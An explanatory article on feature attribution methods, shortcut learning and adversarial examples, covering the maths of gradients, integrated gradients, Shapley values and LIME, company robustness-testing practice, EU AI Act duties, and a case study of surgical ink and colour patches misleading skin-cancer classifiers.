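# Spurious correlations, adversarial vulnerability and why developers check which input features drive a model

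## What feature influence, spurious correlations and adversarial examples are

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input influenced a machine-learning model's output. Such a model is a program that an algorithm fits to examples. Developers might collect thousands of photographs of moles, each with a doctor's diagnosis, and the algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the diagnoses as closely as possible. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most image and language systems, the rule also depends on too many internal numbers for anyone to work it out by reading them, so developers have to measure what drives an answer.

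A feature here is one part of the model's input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. An attribution method scores each feature's influence on one output, and each score is called an attribution. For images, developers usually draw the attributions as colour over the pixels to make a heat map, also called a saliency map.

Developers can use attributions to look for reliance on a spurious correlation, which is a statistical link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the collected data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, if doctors draw on the skin around the moles that worry them most, ink will be correlated with cancer in the photographs even though it isn't a symptom. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that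 do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Other researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study this problem under different names and mostly cite their own members.

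Models also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the values in a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a leading image classifier of the time gave it a different label. A model's adversarial robustness is how well its answers stay correct under such changes, up to a stated size. Developers can improve it through adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples made to fool it.

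Researchers and companies claim that measuring feature influence before a model's release has two benefits. The first is exposing shortcuts. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A developer could study the raw data for a long time without noticing the correlation, but the ID number would appear in any list of the features behind a prediction. The second benefit is helping developers verify adversarial robustness. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports both ideas in company practice, where feature influence helps developers search for the smallest change that flips a model's answer.

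### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. This held-out test catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same patterns, spurious or genuine, in both parts of the data.

Suppose ink appears on 90% of the malignant moles and 10% of the benign ones in both the training and test data. The rule "ink means cancer" then has a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test flags) of 90% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears) of 90%, so its overall accuracy is also 90%. At a clinic that uses no ink, the same rule labels every mole benign, so its sensitivity falls to zero and its specificity rises to 100%. If one mole in ten at that clinic is malignant, the rule is still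 right 90% of the time, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see no change.

Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on is called distribution shift. More data from the original source would not reveal the problem, because even a test set a hundred times larger would only estimate the 90% more precisely.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: sorting by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the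 same answers on pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on those pictures can't show which one the network learned.

An external test, which uses data from a source that supplied no training data, can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, but only if that correlation is missing or different in the new data. If a second clinic also marked suspicious moles, the model would still score a misleadingly high 90% on that clinic's data.

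Before the final test, developers also choose between candidate models using data from the same source, and Delzer and Bender point out that the spurious correlation is often present at that stage too. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. The word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One classifier was trained on the original messages and the other on a version without many of these misleading words. The first scored 94.0% on held-out messages and the second 88.6%, so a developer relying on that test would have chosen the first. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, however, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

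Ribeiro and colleagues then showed people with no training in machine learning the words that most influenced each classifier's answers, and these people could generally pick the better classifier. That supports the first claim, but the task was easy, since anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted it at first, and three did after seeing which image regions drove its answers. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the pictures a second time, since every student answered the same questions about them twice.

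### How the main methods compute influence

Write $f(x)$ for the score that a model computes from an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. In a classifier, a score above some threshold means one answer and a score below it the other. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes as feature $i$ changes while everything else stays fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps of this kind for image classifiers. A gradient describes sensitivity and takes no account of how much of the feature is present. Multiplying the two gives gradient times input:

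$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature model whose score climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At the value 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods assign the feature no influence, although it accounts for the whole score. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves to the real input in a straight line:

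$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice, a computer takes 20 to 300 steps along the line, averages the gradients at those steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature. The attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. In the flat example, the method gives the feature an attribution of 1.

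Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time in every possible order, recording how much the score changes when feature $i$ is added, and averaging those changes. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method SHAP on this formula and handled missing features by averaging the model's score over the data. They proved that, for a fixed definition of a missing feature, no other additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable. One is that a feature's attribution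 never falls when a change to the model makes the feature count for more. The number of sets $S$ doubles with every extra feature, so developers use a sample of them for all but small inputs.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the model's interior. It deletes random selections of words or image patches, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple formula $g$ to the results:

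$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The first term measures how badly $g$ imitates the model, with copies close to the original counting for more (that is the role of $\pi_x$), and the second penalises complicated formulas. The weights in the winning formula are the attributions. Occlusion is plainer still. It covers a patch $p$ and records how far the score falls:

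$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered}).$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the original use of occlusion, in which researchers moved a grey square across a photograph to find out whether a classifier was using the object or its surroundings. Other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, pass the score backwards through the network to the input.

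These methods can disagree without any of them being incorrect. For example, a model's score might be the smaller of two features, which have values of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, above all how a feature's absence is defined. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

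### A worked example

A model with two features is small enough to check by hand. Let a mole's score be

score = 3 × ink + 2 × irregularity − 2,

where ink is 1 if there is ink on the skin and 0 otherwise, and irregularity runs from 0 for a smooth outline to 1 for a very ragged one. A score above zero means malignant. A benign mole with an irregularity of 0.3 scores 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 without ink, which is correct. With ink it scores +1.6, and the model calls it cancer.

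The table gives the attributions for the mole with ink. For the row with an average baseline, we assume that half the moles in the data have ink and that irregularity averages 0.5.

| Method | Question | Ink | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change with this feature? | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | What does the feature's value contribute at that rate? | 3.0 | 0.6 |
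| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | How much of the change from the baseline score came through this feature? | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | What does the feature add, on average over all orders of arrival? | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| SHAP, average baseline | What does it add compared with the average mole? | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| LIME, no complexity penalty | What weight does it get in a simple imitation of the model? | 3.0 | 0.6 |
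| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without it? | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Ink ranks first in every row. It accounts for 3.0 of the 3.6 points between the baseline score of −2 and the final score of +1.6. When the baseline is the average mole, irregularity counts slightly towards "benign", because this mole's irregularity of 0.3 is below average.

The methods agree closely because the model is linear, meaning that each feature adds to the score at a constant rate. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that gradient times input, occlusion and several related methods give the same results on linear models. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution method that meets three common conditions equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero when the model is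 linear. The remainder need not be zero for a neural network, so the rows of such a table can differ more.

An attribution of 3.0 doesn't show that ink is spurious, because a genuine symptom with the same weight would get the same attribution. Someone who knows that ink is not a sign of disease has to make that judgment. A developer who already suspects the ink can run a paired test, which compares the model's scores for the same mole with and without ink, here +1.6 and −1.4. Attribution requires no prior suspicion, but it does require the right input. On a mole without ink, every method in the table with a zero baseline gives ink an attribution of zero, and only the plain gradient still shows the 3.

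In a real photograph, ink covers a patch of many pixels, and a viewer can recognise the patch if the attributions cluster on it. Some cues have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a rule that no selection of image patches can express.

### Small changes that add up

The model could also have 10,000 more features, the pixels of a 100 × 100 photograph with brightness from 0 to 1. Each has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and in the original picture their contributions cancel out, so the benign mole without ink still scores −1.4. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. Each change raises the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together raise it by 2.0, to +0.6, and the model classifies the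 mole as cancerous.

The attack moves the score so far because the pixel changes all push it in the same direction. If the attacker chose brighter or darker at random for each pixel, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02, a hundredth as far. The attack also changes each pixel more than it needs to, since any shift above 0.014 per pixel is enough. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a general recipe for changing the sign of a linear classifier's score, which is to shift each input by twice the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that means 0.028 per pixel, which turns −1.4 into +1.4.

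For models in general, suppose that no feature may change by more than a small amount ε. Then, to a first approximation,

$$|f(x + \delta) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon \sum_{i} \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| \quad \text{if every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The score moves by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. In the example, this limit is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0, and the attack reaches it exactly. The bound is exact for a linear model, but for a nonlinear model it holds only as far as the gradients stay roughly constant. A strict guarantee would need to use the largest gradient sum anywhere within the permitted range. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive the same relation for the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*.

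Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images in which every pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that made an error more likely. The shift is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The same method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Adversarial training of a larger version reduced the error rate to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

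Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that, for a given average weight, the possible damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that developers normally start a network with smaller weights when it has more inputs, so the damage grows only with the square root of their number. Quadrupling the number of pixels in a picture therefore makes the network about twice as vulnerable. This growth persisted after training and faded only when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues strongly penalised large gradients.

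Researchers disagree about how far the linear picture holds for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave in a strongly non-linear way even very close to an input, and more so in the adversarial direction than in random ones. But in experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, average gradient size closely tracked average vulnerability. Both findings can be true if gradients predict damage well across a dataset but less reliably for a single image.

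The ink shortcut and the pixel weakness look different in the attributions. The ink feature gets a single score of 3.0, while the 10,000 pixels get scores of at most 0.01 each, which look like empty background on a heat map whose colours run up to 3.0. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) makes a similar point about networks that search real telescope images for galaxies whose gravity bends light. It notes that a single pixel has a negligible effect on the classification, so occlusion has to cover larger regions. The causes of the two problems may still overlap. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, because the tiny changes alter patterns that are highly predictive in the data but invisible to people.

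A developer who wants to use attributions to judge robustness therefore has to add up the absolute gradients rather than look at the brightest spot on the map. A large sum suggests the model may be vulnerable, but a small sum is weak evidence that it is robust, because the score can be flat at the input and steep a short distance away, as in the one-feature model whose gradient was zero at the value 2.

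## How companies check feature influence before release

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out how companies were using explanations of their models. Their paper appeared in 2020, so it describes practice before large language models came into wide use. They found that explanations mostly served engineers checking a model before deployment and rarely reached the people affected by its decisions, such as loan applicants.

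About twenty of the interviews were with data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells software for explaining models, led this part of the study, so it had a commercial interest in the answers. Most of the data scientists wanted help finding out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Several worried about distribution shift after release. One team could already compute how far each feature had drifted since training, but wanted to know which drifting features had much influence on the model. Data scientists at financial firms, where every model has to pass an internal audit, wanted to check whether slight changes to inputs caused unexpectedly large changes in the output.

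The other interviews, with roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations, covered explanations already in use. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice for AI, and about half were academic or non-profit bodies, so the results can't show how common any practice was among companies in general. Feature attribution was by far the most popular kind of explanation in this group, and Shapley values were its most popular form.

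Attributions often conflicted with what domain experts believed, partly because the models had learned spurious correlations. An engineer could treat such a conflict as a sign of a faulty model, but a company would hesitate to give a customer that attribution as the reason for a refusal. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. One research scientist said that "higher-ups" had strongly promoted explainability, but Bhatt and colleagues add that it sometimes became a formality.

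### Using attributions to judge a model

Bhatt and colleagues describe an unnamed organisation, Organisation A, that helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then stress-test it, and loan officers and other decision-makers compare its outputs with their own judgment. Organisation A then computes Shapley values, which the risk analysts review before launch to see whether the model uses the same features a person would.

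Organisation A presents attributions as percentages, for example that age accounted for 55% of a decision. It calculates each percentage by dividing the size of that attribution by the sum of the sizes of all the attributions. In the mole example, ink would account for 83% of the score with a zero baseline (3.0 out of 3.6) and 79% with an average baseline (1.5 out of 1.9). The percentage therefore depends on the baseline, even though it looks like a plain fact about the decision.

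This review could catch a feature that nobody would defend, such as a patient's ID number in a diagnosis. It is less likely to catch a feature that sounds sensible but predicts repayment only in the collected data, because the analysts judge features by their own expectations.

Companies face the same difficulty when they choose a method. Organisation A compared LIME unfavourably with Shapley values because LIME gave explanations that didn't match human intuition. LIME's results do vary with the random copies it generates, which is a known weakness. But a method that correctly exposed a shortcut would also give an unexpected explanation, so agreement with intuition is a poor test of accuracy. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tables of data, finds that no method is best under all conditions and warns against choosing one by reputation.

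Decision-makers at these institutions can also see the attributions, but this may not improve their decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values across 3,735 cases in which people worked with a model. It warns that the usual benchmarks may favour explanations that encourage people to defer to the model without improving their decisions.

Organisation B works on detecting facial expressions in video of drivers. Its engineers expected their smile detector to rely on the mouth, and it did. However, a detector for raised cheeks, which they had trained on the same data with different labels, also relied on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the second detector was usually right, and a held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

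The engineers could recognise this shortcut because they knew that a detector of raised cheeks should use the cheeks, and a heat map shows whether it does. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that simple gradient-based methods can detect spurious correlations, but this example supports the claim only for cues that occupy a specific part of the image and that an engineer can recognise as wrong. They don't report how often the detector erred, or whether anyone ran a paired test with the mouth covered.

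Organisation B also struggled with scale. Its engineers could look through the heat maps for one video, but they had 100 million frames and found no useful way to combine the maps. A given pixel may show the driver's mouth in one frame and the window in the next, so its average attribution has no clear meaning. Organisation A planned to average attributions across loan applicants, which is possible because the income column in a table of applications always holds income. Organisation B considered having a program group similar heat maps, but people would still have had to work out what each group showed.

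The company partly addressed the problem by changing the design of its models. To detect drowsiness, it trained a separate neural network for each sign that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or yawning, and fed the results into a simple final model. Engineers could then see how much each sign contributed to the final answer, but they still couldn't be sure what each network relied on. The yawning network, for example, could have learned a shortcut of its own.

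### Measuring how far an input has to change

Organisation D checks images that users upload to public platforms for adult and violent content. Some users try to get banned images past the filter, so its quality-assurance team measures how much an image has to change before the model fails to detect it. The team searches for the smallest such change, called the minimum perturbation, with a method known as projected gradient descent:

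$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x^0+\mathcal{S}}\Bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^t), y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The search works as follows:

1. Start with an image that the model correctly detects.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel. Its sign shows whether a brighter or a darker pixel would make the error larger.
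3. Shift every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. If the total change now exceeds the permitted range $\mathcal{S}$, replace the image with the nearest one inside the range. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
5. Run the model on the result. If it still detects the content, return to step 2 and compute new gradients. If it doesn't, stop and record the distance from the original image.

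The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The team averages it over a random sample of test images and treats a larger average as a sign of a more robust model. It uses the average to compare candidate models and successive versions of the same model.

For the 10,000-pixel mole picture, with $\alpha$ set to 0.004, about one brightness step, each round of the search raises the score by 0.4. The score goes from −1.4 to −1.0, −0.6, −0.2 and then +0.2, which means malignant, so the search stops after four rounds. By then every pixel has changed by 0.016, which gives a distance of 0.016 × √10,000 = 1.6. If the permitted range were only 0.01 per pixel, the projection would hold the score at −0.4 and the search would never succeed.

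The true minimum distance in this example is 1.4, or 0.014 per pixel. The search overshot because its steps were large, and smaller steps would bring it closer. In a neural network, the gradients can also point in a poor direction, so the search may miss a much smaller change that would have worked, making the model seem more robust than it is. A successful search proves that the model can fail at the distance it found, but not that the model is safe at shorter distances.

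The average can hide a few images that need almost no alteration, and it reflects only one way of measuring a change. If a user shifts a banned picture a few pixels sideways, most of the pixel values may change and the distance may be large, although a person would see practically the same picture.

Organisation D noticed that its more robust models had more convincing gradients, meaning that they were concentrated on the relevant parts of the image. This agrees with research on adversarial training, which discourages a model from using patterns that people can't see. Bhatt and colleagues give no measurements for this observation, and a model with convincing gradients isn't necessarily robust.

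The search uses gradients to decide which way to move each pixel, but the team looks only at the final distance, so the robustness figure doesn't depend on anyone interpreting an attribution. A search without gradients could produce the same kind of figure. Organisation C, which works in healthcare, computes a similar average distance with a method that needs no access to the model's internals.

Organisation E does use attributions in its robustness test. It moderates text on forums and similar platforms, and one of its models labels posts as positive or negative. The team wants to know how few words have to change before the label flips. For each word $x_i$ in a post, it computes

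$$C_{x_i} = \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the model's confidence in the label $y$ that it has chosen. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so it is possible to take a gradient with respect to a word. The team ranks the words by this gradient, alters the most influential ones first, and counts how many it has to alter before the label changes. It is especially interested in posts that the model has got wrong, such as a negative post labelled positive, and in how little it takes to correct them.

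A 40-word post contains 780 pairs of words and 9,880 groups of three, and each word could have several replacements. Starting with the most influential words in the ranking avoids testing most of these combinations. Researchers use the same idea to attack text models.

A wrong attribution does less harm at Organisation E than at Organisation A or B. If the gradient ranks the words badly, the team alters unimportant words first and its count comes out too high, which makes the model look more robust than it is. But any flip the team finds is real, because it has run the model on the altered post. At Organisations A and B, reviewers could approve a model that relies on a shortcut because of a wrong attribution, and the review as described includes no later step that would reveal the mistake.

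### Practice since 2020

Feature attribution has remained common. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that 75% of firms were using AI. *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that 81% of the respondents using AI had some method for explaining their models. The most popular methods were general rankings of features and Shapley values.

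Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had recently used explanation methods. Only six worked in industry and 24 were academics, so the results reflect research more than company practice. Feature attribution was again the most popular approach, and its 24 users named 16 different techniques. As in 2020, respondents most often intended their explanations for other machine-learning specialists (21 people), though 17 also wrote for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts.

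Eighteen of the 34 used explanations to debug or improve a model, and only three used them to comply with regulations. Most found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not checked whether theirs were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, which is the same weakness as in Organisation A's review.

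People who work with text models were less satisfied. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people from industry and five academics between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees mentioned SHAP and LIME most often, but 11 of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes. Some said their usual methods were impractical for large language models because of the models' size and complexity. Most wanted explanations chiefly to justify outputs to users and clients, although several also used them for debugging. Neither study counted how many models teams changed or held back because of an attribution.

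Many companies now also depend on models they didn't build. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority repeated their survey in 2026, about 100 firms completed it. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' safety assurances. A firm that can't see inside a bought model can't compute its gradients, but it can still use occlusion, LIME or sampled Shapley values if the supplier lets it run the model on enough altered inputs.

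### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in the system itself or its surroundings, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against adversarial examples.

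These requirements are also relevant to shortcuts, since a skin-cancer model that relied on ink and failed at a clinic that didn't use it would not be performing consistently. But Article 15 specifies only the result a developer has to achieve, not the method, and it doesn't mention feature attribution. Organisation D's average distance could serve as evidence of robustness, and so could tests that don't use attributions.

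Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the level of robustness the developer has tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording suggests that a developer whose system produces attributions must describe that function, but it doesn't require every developer to build one.

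Recital 72 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states a broader aim, that deployers should be able to understand how a system works and its strengths and limitations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for developers, recommends explanation methods as one way to help meet Article 13. A developer could therefore use feature attribution to help comply with the Act, but neither article requires it.

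Article 13 requires information for deployers, such as a bank, rather than for the people a system makes decisions about, such as loan applicants. For automated decisions about individuals, Bhatt and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase that doesn't specify a method either.

The duties in Articles 13 and 15 don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, reports that the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles.

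One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Developers who follow an official standard can presume that they comply with the duties it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others, including any on measuring robustness, were still in preparation. For now, developers have to choose their own measures, so one company's average pixel distance can't be compared with another's count of altered words.

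## A skin-cancer classifier on the market and surgical pen marks

Moleanalyzer-Pro is a commercial neural network that estimates whether a mole is melanoma, a dangerous form of skin cancer. The German company FotoFinder builds it into a digital dermatoscope, a magnifying camera that doctors use to examine the skin. The network gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the company classes scores of 0.5 or higher as suspicious.

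Doctors often mark a worrying mole with violet surgical ink before removing it, and the ink appears in their photographs. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether this ink affected the classifier's scores. The classifier had been trained on more than 120,000 images and was already approved as a medical device in Europe.

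### The same moles with and without ink

Winkler and colleagues ran a paired test on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They photographed the benign moles, drew on the skin around them and photographed them again. For the melanomas, they added the marks to the photographs digitally, after checking on benign moles that digital ink changed the scores much as real ink did. They made a third set of images by cropping the photographs by hand to remove the marks.

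| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 95.7% | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 100% | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 100% | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

With ink, the number of false alarms more than tripled. The average score of the benign moles rose from 0.16 to 0.54, which is above the threshold for suspicion. The increase in false alarms is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for specificity don't overlap (76% to 90% without ink and 37% to 55% with it). The change in sensitivity comes from a single melanoma, which is too little to draw a conclusion from.

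The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC fell only slightly because every lesion in the marked set had ink, and the melanomas still mostly scored higher than the benign moles. A developer who looked only at the AUC could have missed a fault that more than tripled the false alarms. In a clinic where doctors mark some moles and not others, the AUC would probably fall further, because a marked benign mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

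The classifier did better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removed the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture, and the test can't separate these effects. The comparison between marked and unmarked images is easier to interpret, because the ink was the only intended difference.

This shortcut is especially problematic in practice because doctors mark moles they already find suspicious. A doctor who marks a mole, photographs it and runs the photo through the network may mistake a high score for an independent second opinion when the mark itself raised the score.

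### What the heat maps added

Winkler and colleagues also made heat maps from the network's gradients. In some moles the map highlighted the ink, which fits the increase in false alarms, but in others the network appeared not to use it. The paired test had already shown that specificity fell by 38 percentage points. The maps helped to illustrate this drop, but nobody could have worked out its size from them.

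A map without a bright patch on the ink is also hard to interpret. The ink may have had no influence on the score for that image. But the gradient can also be close to zero because the score has levelled off, even if removing all the ink would lower it substantially.

Heat maps might still have given the developers a reason to run the paired test, but only if their review had included photographs with ink and someone had noticed the pattern and questioned it.

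Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. If so, a random held-out test set would have contained the same imbalance, and relying on ink would have improved the model's score. This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, note that little information about the product's training images is public, so outsiders can't count how many contain ink. Winkler and colleagues recommended that doctors avoid marks in photographs meant for such a network. That would prevent this particular error, but only if every user knows to do it.

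### The same product in Australian clinics

Miller and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-Pro at two clinics in Queensland, Australia, between 2021 and 2024. The doctors were general practitioners with more than ten years' experience examining skin lesions with a dermatoscope. Whenever they suspected melanoma, they photographed the lesion, removed it and sent it to a laboratory. They looked up the network's score only after the consultation, so it couldn't influence their decisions.

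The laboratories found melanoma in 114 of the 373 lesions. The network flagged 72 of these and missed 42, a sensitivity of 63.2%. It also flagged 120 of the 259 other lesions. Its overall accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 81% to 88% in American and European studies of the same product. Calling every lesion benign would have been right 69% of the time, although it would have missed every melanoma. The AUC was about 0.61 at both clinics.

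Ink alone can't explain the network's errors in Australia, where it missed more than a third of the melanomas. In the earlier study, ink raised its scores, and the network flagged all 23 marked melanomas. Its accuracy on the marked set works out at 55%, almost the same as in Australia, but the errors were different.

Miller and colleagues did not identify a cause, and there are several possible ones besides a shortcut. The doctors had already ruled out the obviously harmless lesions, so the network was tested mostly on difficult cases. The melanomas were also at an early stage. Of the 114, 85 had not grown beyond the outer layer of skin, and none of the others was more than a millimetre deep. Two earlier studies of neural networks found worse results on thin melanomas. Miller and colleagues also suspect that the training images may not have suited Australian patients, but they couldn't check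 this without access to the images.

A clinic can use an external test like this one to measure how well a product works on its own patients, which a heat map can't show. To explain a poor result, researchers would also need paired tests of specific suspected causes or a comparison of lesions of similar difficulty in different countries.

### Coloured patches that made cancer look benign

With public data, researchers can count how often a suspicious cue appears in each class before they test whether a classifier relies on it. Many studies train classifiers on the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found coloured calibration patches in 8,973 of the archive's 19,298 benign images and in none of its 2,506 malignant ones. A shortcut based on these patches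 would be more dangerous than one based on ink, because it would lead a classifier to miss cancers.

Nauta and colleagues trained a standard network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its specificity was 75.0% overall, but 99.9% on benign images with patches and 53.7% on those without. The network was therefore worse at recognising ordinary benign moles than the overall figure suggested.

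That difference alone doesn't prove a shortcut, since doctors may have used patches mostly on moles that were easy to recognise as benign. Nauta and colleagues therefore ran paired tests in both directions:

- They removed the patches from benign images and filled the gaps with artificial skin, using a second network trained for the purpose. The classifier now called 21.1% of these moles malignant, having previously got almost all of them right.
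- They pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out any in which the patch would cover part of the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

If a developer had only tested the classifier with the patches removed, they might have been misled into concluding that it mostly used the moles themselves, since it still got 78.8% of them right. The second test showed that a patch could outweigh the signs of cancer in most of the malignant images.

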